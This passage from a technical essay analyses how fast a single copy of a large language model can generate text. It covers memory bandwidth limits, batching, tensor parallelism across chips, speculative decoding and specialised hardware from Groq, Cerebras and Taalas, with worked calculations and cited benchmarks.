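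Multiplications using the same matrix can fall on either side of the corner. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. If the chip reads each matrix once and writes the result once, it moves about 100 megabytes, so the intensity is roughly 1,400 operations per byte and the H100 can run at full speed. Multiplying one of those matrices by a single column of 4,096 numbers takes only 34 million operations, but the chip still has to read the whole 34-megabyte matrix. The intensity is one operation per byte, and the H100 cannot exceed 0.34% of its peak.

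When a language model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens together, so the chip can use each weight many times after fetching it. When the model writes for a single user, it processes one token per forward pass, so the chip does only one multiplication and one addition with each weight it fetches.

### A 70-billion-parameter model on one chip

A model with 70 billion 16-bit (two-byte) weights must read 140 gigabytes for every token it generates. An H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, but suppose for simplicity that the model fits. At the H100's 3.35 terabytes per second, reading the weights takes 42 milliseconds, which limits the model to about 24 tokens per second for one user. The arithmetic for one token is 140 billion operations, which take 0.14 milliseconds at peak speed, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. A chip with ten times the FLOP/s and the same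 memory bandwidth would still generate only about 24 tokens per second.

Reading is much faster than writing. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the chip can fetch the weights once and use them for every token, so arithmetic becomes the limit and reading the whole prompt takes about 0.14 seconds. Writing 1,000 tokens takes 42 seconds. An AI on this hardware could read a long report almost at once, but would need far longer to write out its reasoning about it.

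The example also quantifies the objection that clock rate is not the same as thinking speed. A transistor that switches a billion times per second could switch 42 million times in the 42 milliseconds that one token takes, but most of the time it is idle because no data has arrived.

The model must also read its record of the text so far, called the key-value cache, for every new token, so it generates tokens more slowly as a line of reasoning gets longer. Patel and Singh calculate that the cache for Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with the same number of weights as this example, takes up 1.3 gigabytes when the text is about 4,000 tokens long and 43 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens. At that length, the limit falls from 24 tokens per second to 18.

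### Serving many users together

Operators use the idle arithmetic units by batching, or processing several users' requests together, as in the earlier example of 64 copies on one machine. If the shared weights were the only data to move, an H100 could serve about 295 users at once before arithmetic became the limit. Each user would still get about 24 tokens per second, so total output would rise about 295-fold.

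In practice, each user's separate cache makes the gain smaller. The table applies the roofline model to the same example, with a cache of 1.3 gigabytes per user and, again, no limit on memory capacity.

| Users served together | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141 GB | 24 | 24 | 0.3% |
| 16 | 161 GB | 21 | 330 | 5% |
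| 64 | 226 GB | 15 | 950 | 13% |
| 256 | 484 GB | 7 | 1,800 | 25% |

Going from one user to 256 multiplies total throughput by about 75, but each user receives text at less than a third of the original speed. The highest serial speed in the table is 24 tokens per second. A company that gave the whole chip to one urgent problem would still leave nearly all of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

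The cache also prevents large batches from fully using the chip. Patel and Singh note that the part of the calculation that uses the cache stays memory-bound however many users there are, because each additional user adds both data to read and arithmetic to do.

NVIDIA's H200 directly tests whether memory is the limit, because it is an H100 with more and faster memory but no additional arithmetic capacity. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, from a venture capital firm, reports that the H200 delivers up to 1.9 times the throughput of the H100 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its bandwidth is only about 43% higher, so some of the gain must come from something else. The most likely source is its 76% larger memory, which leaves room for more users' caches.

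A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares two NVIDIA systems running a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. On paper, the newer system should have done at most 1.25 times as much work per dollar, but SemiAnalysis measured up to 2.31 times as much. It attributes the difference to the newer system's larger memory, which let one rack run the model in a layout that did not fit on the older rack.

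FLOP/s is therefore a poor guide to how much AI work a set of chips can do. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares arithmetic capacity with an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its eight-bit arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

### Evidence from supercomputers

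Supercomputer operators have measured the same effect on scientific programs with two benchmarks. High Performance Linpack (HPL), which determines a machine's place in the TOP500 ranking, solves a large set of equations in which almost every variable appears in every equation. High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG) solves equations that each contain only a few of the variables, as in many simulations of heat or flowing air.

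HPL has a far higher arithmetic intensity than HPCG. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that China's LineShine is the fastest machine in the November 2026 ranking. Its HPL run involved about 37.6 million equations. The standard method needs about 3.6 × 10²² operations to solve them, and the table of coefficients takes up 11 petabytes (11 million gigabytes), so the machine does about three million operations per byte of the table. In HPCG, the processor typically reads an eight-byte number and a four-byte label for its position, then does one multiplication and one addition, or one operation for every six bytes.

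The scores in the table below come from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). The shares of peak speed come from Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026) and the HPCG project's list. LineShine's shares are its scores divided by the peak of 2,736 petaFLOP/s given in TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

| Machine | HPL score (petaFLOP/s) | Share of peak | HPCG score (petaFLOP/s) | Share of peak |
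|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2,198 | 80% | 22.0 | 0.8% |
| El Capitan (US) | 1,809 | 66% | 17.4 | 0.6% |
| Frontier (US) | 1,353 | 65% | 14.1 | 0.7% |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 442 | 81% | 16.0 | 3.0% |

The roofline model predicts LineShine's HPCG score fairly well. Dongarra reports that each processor has a peak of 60.3 teraFLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of about 4 terabytes per second. At one operation per six bytes, the memory can supply enough data for 0.67 teraFLOP/s, or 1.1% of peak. The measured figure is 0.8%. HPCG also adds up numbers from across the whole machine at every step, so network delays probably explain part of the difference.

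Fugaku, which dates from 2020, has a fifth of LineShine's HPL score but almost three quarters of its HPCG score. Fugaku's processors have more than four times as much bandwidth for each unit of arithmetic as LineShine's. Further down the list, CHIE-4, which the Japanese company SoftBank built from NVIDIA's AI chips, has less than a third of the HPL score of Switzerland's Alps but a slightly higher HPCG score.

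All 129 machines on HPCG's November 2025 list ran far below their peak speed. The best reached 5.6% of its peak and the worst 0.3%. HPCG uses 64-bit numbers and has little in common with language models, so these scores can't be used to predict how fast an AI would run. But they show that idle arithmetic units, like those in the 70-billion-parameter example, are not unique to AI software or to one company's chips.

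### How much data movement can software avoid?

Programmers have found many ways to move less data, and some of these methods have made AI much faster. Better software might therefore overcome the memory wall, and an AI that was good at programming could presumably find more of them. How much faster a single copy would run depends on what each method saves.

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, speeds up attention, the operation in which a model compares each token with the ones before it. For a text of 8,192 tokens, a simple program calculates a table of 67 million scores in each part of each layer, writes it to HBM and reads it back. At 16 bits per score, the table takes up 134 megabytes, while the data needed to calculate it typically take up about 4 megabytes. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks that fit in SRAM, without ever storing the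 whole table, and gets the same result apart from rounding. This helps a great deal when a model reads a long prompt or trains on long texts. It helps little when the model writes, because each new token needs only one row of the table and the chip still has to read the weights and the cache.

Lower precision does speed up writing. Patel and Singh describe methods that compress weights from 16 bits to three or four with minimal loss of accuracy. At four bits, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 gigabytes, fits on one H100 and could write up to 96 tokens per second instead of 24. Further gains are limited, however, because going from four bits to one could at most quadruple the speed again, probably with a considerable loss of quality.

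Sparse expert models, also known as mixture-of-experts models, split much of each layer into blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion weights but uses only 12.9 billion per token, so it can generate text for a lone user about 3.6 times faster than an ordinary model of the same size. The operator still needs enough memory for all the experts, and the saving shrinks as the batch grows, because different users' tokens need different experts. Mixtral uses two of the eight experts in each layer for each token. If the choices were random, a batch of 16 users would leave any particular expert unused only 1% of the time, so the chip would have to read almost all of them. Sparse models therefore increase the serial speed of one copy more than the total throughput of many copies.

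Designers have also reduced the size of the cache. In the original transformer design, each layer has multiple attention heads that compare tokens in parallel, and each head keeps its own record of the text. In Llama 3 70B, groups of eight heads share one record, which makes the cache eight times smaller. Patel and Singh report that a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek shrinks the cache by about a factor of ten with similar or better quality.

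Another approach is to get more than one token from each reading of the weights. In multi-token prediction, the model guesses several tokens ahead and checks the guesses in a single forward pass. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) reports that, at 150 tokens per second for each user, this cut the cost on one NVIDIA system from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens, with no measurable loss of accuracy on school maths problems. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. Diffusion models go further, since each round refines all the tokens of a passage at once. Ma and Patterson expect such models to need more arithmetic but not more memory bandwidth. If they could reason as well as ordinary language models, moving data would limit speed much less.

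Some software is slow because it wastes time between operations. SemiAnalysis describes TileRT, a program that overlaps memory reads, arithmetic and communication as much as possible. On one server of NVIDIA B200 chips, it ran a model with 744 billion parameters at up to 500 tokens per second for one user, about three times as fast as conventional software on a newer system. Measured speeds can therefore be well below what the memory allows, and better programming can close that gap without new hardware.

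These savings multiply. With four-bit weights, Mixtral would read about 6.5 gigabytes per token, and an H100 could generate up to 520 tokens per second for one user. The limit would be 36 tokens per second for a model that had the same number of weights but used all of them for every token, at 16 bits each. Even at 520 tokens per second, the chip's arithmetic units would be busy for little more than 1% of the time, because using fewer weights also reduces the arithmetic. Once an operator has made these savings, the main way left to speed up a single copy on existing chips is to split it across more of them, though communication between the chips adds delays.

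## The speed limit of a single copy of a large model

The researcher Ege Erdil argues in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that a GPU finishes nothing useful in one clock cycle, so comparing the switching speed of electronics with the firing rate of neurons is misleading. The argument for very fast AI often starts with this comparison.

Erdil's example is NVIDIA's A100, the predecessor of the H100, whose clock ticks about every 0.7 nanoseconds. Reading from the fastest memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next level takes 200 to 350. Including the time to start a task, the chip needs about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, to multiply even two tiny matrices. It uses its arithmetic units well only when the matrices are so large that each multiplication takes about 100 microseconds. Erdil assumes a language model with 100 layers and two multiplications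 per layer that must happen one after another. These 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds per token, so the model can write 50 tokens per second.

A commenter objected that whenever AI has been able to do a task at all, it has done it far faster than people can. Erdil replied that the size of the gap varies enormously. A computer multiplies 32-bit integers at least ten billion times faster than a person, but a language model producing 50 tokens per second writes only about 20 times faster than a quick typist. As a counterexample, he said that in 1997 chess programs on ordinary computers could match the best human players only if they had far more time than their opponents.

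Erdil's point about clock rates still holds, but the figure of 50 tokens per second is out of date. In May 2025, insideHPC's *NVIDIA Reports Blackwell Surpasses 1000 TPS/User Barrier with Meta’s Llama 4 Maverick* (2025) described a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs that generated more than 1,000 tokens per second for one user. Tom's Hardware's *DGX B200 Blackwell node sets world record, breaking over 1,000 TPS/user* gives the exact speed as 1,038. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. In November 2026, a test of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a newer NVIDIA rack reached 848 tokens per second, up from 596 on the same rack about a month before, according to EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. At 1,000 tokens per second, the 100,000-token chain that took 21 minutes in an earlier example would take 100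 seconds.

The old figure was too low because it assumed that every multiplication had to use the chip efficiently. An operator who lets most of the arithmetic units sit idle could do 200 multiplications of 4.5 microseconds each in 0.9 milliseconds. That would allow about 1,100 tokens per second if the weights arrived in time. A single chip's memory cannot deliver a large model's weights that fast, so the operator needs several chips.

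### The best number of chips

To make one copy faster, an operator gives each chip a slice of every weight matrix, a method called tensor parallelism. The chips read their slices at the same time, and each calculates part of the result. They then add up the parts in a step called an all-reduce, which must finish before the next multiplication can start. Giving each chip a few whole layers instead would not produce a token sooner, because the token has to pass through the layers in order and only one chip at a time could work on it.

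In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, his 2025 paper for Epoch AI, Erdil divides the time per token into the delay from communication, which grows with the number of chips, and the time to read the weights, which shrinks. His simplest version assumes that the chips pass data around rings. In a ring of *R* chips, it takes *R* − 1 hops to add up the partial results and another *R* − 1 hops to send the total to every chip. If the operator slices each matrix along both its rows and its columns, each ring needs only about √*N* of the *N* chips. This gives:

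time per token = layers × all-reduces per layer × 2 × hop time × (√*N* − 1) + size of weights / (*N* × memory bandwidth)

The formula leaves out the arithmetic, which takes far less time than reading the weights when there is only one user.

The earlier model, with 70 billion 16-bit weights running on H100s, has 80 layers. Each layer has four multiplications that must happen in order, two for attention and two in the block that follows, and each multiplication needs an all-reduce. If a hop takes 1 microsecond, the communication delay is 0.64 milliseconds × (√*N* − 1), and reading the weights takes 41.8 milliseconds divided by *N*.

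| Chips | Communication delay | Time to read weights | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | 41.8 ms | 24 |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.2 ms | 156 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 236 |
| 64 | 4.5 ms | 0.7 ms | 195 |
| 260 | 9.7 ms | 0.2 ms | 102 |

A single copy of the model runs fastest on about 26 chips, taking 4.2 milliseconds per token. Each additional chip adds more delay than it saves, and using 260 chips would cut the speed by more than half. A company with 260 chips would do better to run ten copies of the model on 26 chips each.

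Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives the best number for any model:

best *N* = (time to read the weights on one chip / (layers × all-reduces per layer × hop time))^(2/3)

For this model, that is (41.8 / 0.32)^(2/3), or about 26. By the same calculation, doubling the memory bandwidth would raise the maximum speed from 236 to 310 tokens per second, while halving the hop time would raise it to 364. Faster communication therefore helps a single copy more than faster memory does, once the operator has spread the model over the best number of chips.

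This simple model errs in both directions. In large groups, operators would replace the rings with a tree-shaped pattern, in which delay grows more slowly, so the decline beyond 26 chips would be gentler than in the table. Chips could also use the waiting time to load the next weights into their on-chip memory. But the formula ignores the time it takes to start each all-reduce, which is often longer than the hops. If each of the 320 all-reduces took 30 microseconds, as with the common method described earlier, they would take 9.6 milliseconds in total, more than twice the time per token that the formula predicts.

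Larger models are slower even on the number of chips that maximizes their speed. The simple formula gives a maximum of 966 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, and 86 for Google's PaLM, with 540 billion. Erdil derives a rule of thumb that the maximum speed of a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) is inversely proportional to the square root of its parameter count. Google engineers' measurements on their own chips fit this well, with best times per token of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. By this rule, a dense model with a hundred times more parameters would generate text about ten times more slowly on the same kind of chip.

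### What the full model and real services give

Erdil's full model includes the delays that the simple one leaves out. Each all-reduce takes 6.8 microseconds to start and each multiplication about 4, with a further delay when the chips are in different servers. The model also accounts for limited bandwidth between chips and assumes that memory delivers only 75% of its rated speed. With these limits, the 70-billion-parameter model reaches at most 189 tokens per second, on 24 chips. This is lower than the simple result, even though Erdil now assumes eight-bit weights and speculative decoding, a method of guessing tokens in advance. Llama 3.1 405B reaches 122 tokens per second on 48 chips.

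Most operators would not pay for the maximum speed. In Erdil's calculation of the best balance between speed and price, seven chips serve 136 users of the 70-billion-parameter model at 107 tokens per second each. Giving one user 24 chips raises the speed by 77%, but each token then takes more than 250 times as much chip time.

The full model also suggests that new chips have raised serial speed slowly. For the same model with eight-bit weights, the calculated maximum for one copy is 105 tokens per second on NVIDIA's V100 from 2017, 132 on the A100 from 2020 and 152 on the H100 from 2022. That is a 45% increase over a period in which memory bandwidth almost quadrupled.

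These limits roughly matched the speeds of services in 2024, when the fastest provider using NVIDIA chips served Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second and Llama 3 8B at about 400. The 8-billion-parameter model fell further short of the speed predicted by the simple formula, probably because startup delays take up a larger share of the time when there are fewer weights to read.

More recent measurements are higher, but much of the gain comes from speculative decoding, which guesses tokens ahead. *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (Zeng and Zanette, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B, running for a single user on H200 GPUs, generated 67 tokens per second normally and 182 with the paper's version of speculative decoding. Nemotron 3.5, a sparse model that uses 12 billion of its 120 billion parameters for each token, went from 208 to 485.

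### How much faster could future chips be?

Erdil calculated what existing chips and communication software could do. In *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025), Davies, Crago and colleagues at NVIDIA asked what better hardware would allow. Like Erdil's model, theirs, called LIMINAL, adds communication delay to the time for reading weights. The main difference is that they assume much faster communication. Each layer needs three all-reduces, and they assume each takes 1.5 microseconds even among 128 chips, based on delays that other kinds of fast links have achieved. Erdil's ring formula gives about 21 microseconds for an all-reduce among that many chips.

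The table below shows their results for one user, with eight-bit weights and about 4,000 tokens of text. Each chip has a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, similar to that of each of the two joined chips in a B200.

| Chips | Llama 3 70B, tokens per second | Llama 3 405B, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 486 | 86 |
| 32 | about 1,200 | 290 |
| 128 | about 2,100 | 776 |

With such fast communication, adding chips keeps increasing the speed up to 128 chips, the largest group that Davies and colleagues consider for splitting a layer. But using sixteen times as many chips makes the larger model only nine times faster. At 128 chips, each token takes 1.29 milliseconds, including 0.57 milliseconds that the chips spend waiting for all-reduces. With 128,000 tokens of text, the speed falls slightly to 743 tokens per second.

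They then compare this chip with four others. The first two use newer kinds of stacked memory, with bandwidths of 18 and 30 terabytes per second. The third keeps the whole model in SRAM and reads 117 terabytes per second, and the fourth is a wafer-scale design that reads 2,250 terabytes per second. Faster memory helps a lot at first and then much less. At 18 terabytes per second, slightly below the bandwidth of NVIDIA's current Rubin GPU, the formula gives about 1,400 tokens per second for the 405-billion-parameter model on 128 chips. Infinitely fast memory would raise this to only about 1,760, because the 0.57 milliseconds of waiting would remain.

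Davies and colleagues therefore conclude that an all-reduce has to take around 1 microsecond, or much of the extra bandwidth goes to waste. They expect hardware to reach more than 2,000 tokens per second for one user, depending on the model. With long texts, their estimates for the more advanced memories range from 1,500 to 2,800.

Davies and colleagues think that 10,000 tokens per second would need smaller models, shorter texts or algorithms that do more in parallel. The arithmetic supports them, because at that speed each token has to be ready in 100 microseconds. The 405-billion-parameter model needs 378 all-reduces per token, three for each of its 126 layers, which leaves 0.26 microseconds for each all-reduce even if everything else took no time. They assume delays that short only within groups of fewer than 16 chips, and groups that small would take too long to read the weights from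 any of the three stacked memories.

LIMINAL estimates the maximum speed the hardware permits, and real systems are slower. When its designers tested one large multiplication on an H100, it took 736 microseconds instead of the predicted 146, mostly because of inefficient software. They also compared LIMINAL with a detailed simulation of a commercial chip, in which speeds were 44% to 64% of LIMINAL's predictions. The 405-billion-parameter model, for example, ran at 283 tokens per second instead of 495. But LIMINAL underestimates the speed of sparse models with a single user. For DeepSeek-V3, it counts the time to read all 671 billion weights for every token, although the model uses only about 37 billion of them.

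### Guessing ahead

Developers can speed up a copy beyond these limits either by shortening the span, the chain of steps that must happen in order, or by cutting the overhead that makes each step take longer than necessary. Speculative decoding shortens the chain when its guesses are right.

The method works like multi-token prediction, described earlier, but in its standard form a separate small, fast model makes the guesses. The large model checks them in one forward pass, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each guess. If that probability is at least as high as the small model's, the software accepts the guess. Otherwise, it accepts the guess with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the small model's. For example, if the small model gave a word a probability of 50% and the large model gives it 40%, the software keeps the word 80% of the time.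 At the first rejection, the software discards the remaining guesses and picks a replacement using the large model's probabilities, corrected for the guesses it would have accepted. The resulting text has exactly the same distribution as if the large model had written it alone.

Suppose a pass of the large model takes 10 milliseconds, the small model takes 1 millisecond to guess each token, and the software accepts 80% of guesses. Five guesses and a check by the large model take 15 milliseconds and yield 3.4 tokens on average, so each token takes 4.5 milliseconds instead of 10. Ten guesses would also take about 4.5 milliseconds per token, because the later guesses usually follow a mistake and are discarded. For Llama models, Epoch AI found acceptance rates of 70% to 90%.

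Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested several versions of the method in vLLM, a program many companies use to run language models. In one test, guessing ahead made a 70-billion-parameter model 1.96 times faster for one user and 1.72 times faster for 32. For an 8-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, the speedup fell from 1.73 times for one user to 1.21 times for 128. With many users, the chip has little idle arithmetic capacity left, so checking wrong guesses takes time away from useful work. Speculative decoding therefore helps most when a machine runs only one copy, which is the case that matters for serial speed. The gains were about as large on long chains of reasoning as on ordinary text.

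Checking the guesses with the large model took most of the time in these tests. Liu, Yu and colleagues estimate that a system that chose the best guessing method for each position could run 4.9 times faster than one without guessing. When a model edits computer code, simply copying phrases from the earlier text can work better than a trained guesser, because much of the output repeats the input.

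Newer versions keep the small model working while the large one checks its guesses. In *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026), the small model prepares for several possible results of the check, so its next guesses are often ready immediately. The paper reports an average speedup of almost five times over ordinary generation. Zeng and Zanette measured only 2.4 times when they ran the same method on Llama 3.1 70B, perhaps partly because they sampled words more randomly. *Parallel-Parallel Speculative Decoding* (2026) also runs the two models at the same time to avoid waiting for the small one, and reports 858 tokens per second for an 8-billion-parameter model on H100s.

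How far could better guessing go? Pankratov and Alistarh (2025), in *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light*, prove a limit for a broad class of methods. When the large model can check many candidate tokens at once, the average number of tokens gained per pass is at most about

ln(*P*) / *μ*

where *P* is the number of candidates it can check without slowing down, and *μ* is the average entropy of its predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are. The guesses form a tree that branches wherever the next token is in doubt, and the number of branches grows exponentially with depth.

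For Llama 3.1 8B, Pankratov and Alistarh measured an average entropy of 0.68, about the same as choosing between two equally likely tokens. Checking 60 candidates then yields about 6 tokens per pass, and getting 12 would require checking 3,600. Checking a million times as many candidates would yield less than five times as many tokens per pass. Llama 3.3 70B's next token is much more predictable, with an entropy of 0.15, so the same formula gives about 27 tokens per pass with 60 candidates. The systems that Zeng and Zanette tested gained about three to nine tokens per pass, so there is room for better guessers, especially with large models.

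The theorem assumes that uncertainty follows the same pattern at every position, which the paper acknowledges is unreasonable for real language. It also assumes that the large model chooses randomly among likely tokens and that the outcome is unknown in advance. If the model always picked its most likely token, a perfect guesser could be right every time. Zeng and Zanette found a partial way around the second assumption. Their software draws the random numbers before the small model starts guessing, so the small model can use them to make guesses that are more likely to be accepted. This made generation up to 24.6% faster than the same systems without it. In practice, the computation a good guesser requires may therefore matter more than the theorem. A guesser that could predict every step of a large model's reasoning would need much of the large model's ability.

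### Fewer steps in each pass

Developers can also shorten the chain inside each forward pass. They can build a model with fewer but wider layers. In Erdil's simple formula, a 70-billion-parameter model with 40 layers instead of 80 would need half as many all-reduces, and its maximum speed would rise from 236 to 364 tokens per second. They can also run attention and the block that follows it at the same time, as Google did in PaLM. This leaves two all-reduces in a row per layer instead of four and gives the same maximum speed of 364 tokens per second.

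Both changes lower the span, but a model with fewer steps in each pass may have to generate more tokens to solve the same problem. The humanoid control experiment described earlier suggests that having fewer steps can be a serious handicap. But a model can have more parameters without having more layers. DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters in total than Llama 3.1 405B, but it has 61 layers and the Llama model has 126. In Erdil's full model, DeepSeek-V3 reaches 215 tokens per second and the Llama model reaches 122, partly because DeepSeek-V3 reads fewer weights per token.

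Diffusion-style generation would change the chain more radically. A diffusion model that wrote 256 tokens in 32 rounds would need only an eighth as many passes as a model that writes them one at a time. But if hard reasoning took 256 rounds, diffusion would not reduce the number of passes. *Your GPU Is Mostly Waiting* (Bartlett, 2026), a guide for people who run AI models at home, lists diffusion among the ideas that might help but are not ready yet. Diffusion is already used in a smaller way in speculative decoding. DFlash uses a diffusion model to guess a block of tokens at once, and an ordinary language model then checks them.

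### Faster messages between chips

Other methods leave the span unchanged and cut the overhead around each step, some of which is unrelated to communication. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that an H100 running models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for one user used only 27% of its memory bandwidth, while the L4, a much slower NVIDIA chip, used 81% of its own. The H100 finished each small task so quickly that it spent much of its time waiting for the server's main processor to start the next one. Programmers can avoid most of this delay by combining the whole forward pass into a single task, called a megakernel.

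All-reduces then take up a larger share of the time. In *SiFAR*, Taneja, Saxena and colleagues (2026) used a megakernel to run Llama 3.1 8B on H200 GPUs. Going from one GPU to eight cut the time per token from 2.73 to 1.43 milliseconds, making the model only 1.9 times faster. All-reduces accounted for 30% of the time on eight GPUs.

Chips spend much of an all-reduce checking that the others are ready. Before the transfer, each chip must confirm that its partial result is complete. Afterwards, each must confirm that all the others have finished reading its data before overwriting it. For the small messages exchanged when serving a single user, these two checks took 32% to 62% of the total time.

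Taneja and colleagues made three changes. Each chip alternates between two storage areas, so it can write new results while others are still reading the old ones, which makes the second check unnecessary. The switch that connects the chips adds up the numbers and sends each chip the total, which reduces data transfer. Finally, each chip starts fetching data without first checking that the others are ready. A marker sent with the data shows whether they were, and if not, the chip tries again. Retries are rare because the chips all do the same work at almost the same pace.

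Together, these changes cut the delay of an all-reduce by up to 52%. On eight GPUs, the 8-billion-parameter model ran 18.6% faster, and a sparse model with 397 billion parameters ran 13.1% faster. Taneja and colleagues also removed the all-reduces entirely to measure the most that speeding them up could gain. This makes the output meaningless, but the smaller model ran 43% faster, at about 1,000 tokens per second. Even then, eight GPUs were less than three times as fast as one, because delays inside each chip remained and the software could not keep the memory fully busy.

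## How much specialised chips raise the limit

GPUs have to run many kinds of program, so their designers cannot remove every delay that slows a language model. Three companies have built chips that give up some of this flexibility for speed. Groq keeps a model's weights in SRAM on the chip instead of in HBM beside it. Cerebras also uses SRAM, but on a chip as large as a whole silicon wafer, so fewer messages have to leave the chip. Taalas's chip never has to fetch the weights because they are built into its circuit.

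### Weights in on-chip memory

NVIDIA took over Groq's technology in a $20 billion deal in December 2025 and now sells it as the Groq 3 LPX. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia presents Groq 3 LPX architecture* (2026) describes a rack of 256 chips, each with about 500 megabytes of SRAM and no HBM. Together they can read 40 petabytes (40 million gigabytes) per second. At that rate, each chip can read its entire memory in about 3 microseconds, while a Rubin GPU needs 15 milliseconds to read its much larger memory.

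Splitting a model over so many chips would normally add a lot of communication delay. Groq's designers left out the features that make a processor's timing unpredictable, such as guessing which instruction comes next. The software that prepares the model can therefore plan the exact clock cycle when each number leaves one chip and reaches another. This removes the readiness checks that slowed the GPUs in Taneja and colleagues' tests. A message from chip to chip takes 350 nanoseconds, about a third of the hop time in the earlier 26-chip example.

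In August 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured the Groq rack at 3,431 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, a 31-billion-parameter Google model, with 100,000 tokens of text. The next-fastest public service reached 870. The comparison exaggerates the rack's lead, because it handled one request at a time over a private connection while the other services were serving many customers. The rack took 0.29 milliseconds per token. If each weight is stored in eight bits, reading the weights takes about 1% of that time and the arithmetic takes less. Most of the rest is probably delay between steps, which faster memory would not shorten.

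The weakness of this design is its limited memory capacity. Tom's Hardware calculates that a 31-billion-parameter model with eight-bit weights needs about 62 of these chips, while a single Rubin GPU could hold nine copies of it. A model with a trillion four-bit weights would fill about 1,000 chips, or four racks. Ma and Patterson note that Groq and Cerebras both tried to rely on SRAM alone, but language models soon outgrew it and both companies had to add external memory.

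NVIDIA puts 12 terabytes of ordinary memory in each Groq rack for large models and has Rubin GPUs and Groq chips work together on every layer. The GPUs can store the long record of the text and do the attention step, while the Groq chips do the block that follows. This saves SRAM, but data then has to cross between the machines in every layer, which brings back some of the delay.

### A whole wafer as one chip

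Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, which manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips. This kind of chip also set the molecular dynamics records. Cerebras (2026) reports that its current wafer has 900,000 cores, 44 gigabytes of SRAM and a memory bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second. At that rate, it can read its whole memory in about 2 microseconds. The cores exchange partial results across the silicon instead of over cables.

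Large models do not fit on one wafer, so Cerebras puts a few whole layers on each and passes each token from wafer to wafer. Wafers, unlike GPUs, finish their layers quickly enough that a single copy of the model still runs fast this way. While one wafer processes one user's token, the others can process other users' tokens.

In May 2026, about 20 of these machines ran Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 981 tokens per second. The model has a trillion four-bit weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. VentureBeat (2026) reports that this was 6.7 times as fast as the best GPU-based cloud service and 23 times as fast as the median service. In August, OpenAI offered selected customers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). Cerebras says the model used the same weights, precision and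 reasoning settings as the standard service.

At 981 tokens per second, each token takes about a millisecond. Twenty wafers could read all their memory in about 40 microseconds, and twenty messages between wafers take another 100. The rest of the millisecond therefore goes mostly to the many small steps inside each wafer. Since Cerebras used speculative decoding, a full pass through the model probably took longer than a millisecond.

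A higher clock rate shortens every step on the wafer. Cerebras's CS-4, announced in August 2026, uses the same type of wafer as its predecessor, the CS-3, at twice the clock rate. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) estimates that it will reach nearly 4,000 tokens per second on the largest models, compared with 2,000 for the CS-3. But the CS-3 ran Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol at less than half its estimated speed, so the estimate for the CS-4 may also be too high. Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference* reports a test speed of more than 4,400 tokens per second on GPT-OSS-120B, a much smaller model.

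Cerebras also says that the CS-4 can run models with more than 50 trillion parameters at over 1,000 tokens per second. With four-bit weights, such a model would take up 25 terabytes and fill about 570 wafers. If each message from one wafer to the next takes 2 microseconds, the messages alone would take 1.1 milliseconds per pass, but the claimed speed allows less than 1 millisecond per token. That speed is therefore possible only if the model produces several tokens per pass by guessing ahead, or if some of the weights are stored elsewhere.

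### Weights built into the circuit

Taalas, a Canadian company founded in 2023, designs a separate chip for each model. Its first chip, the HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B. Bajic, the company's co-founder, puts its speed at 17,000 tokens per second for one user in *The path to ubiquitous AI*. In *AI inference cast in silicon*, heise online reports getting almost 16,000 from the public demonstration. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, did not post a video because the answers appear so quickly that it would look like a still image.

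The HC1 has 53 billion transistors for 8 billion weights, or fewer than seven per weight, including the circuits that do the arithmetic. Ordinary SRAM needs about six transistors to store a single bit. Fixing the weights therefore saves so much space that the whole model fits on one chip of normal size, with no need for communication between chips. The chip also needs no HBM or liquid cooling.

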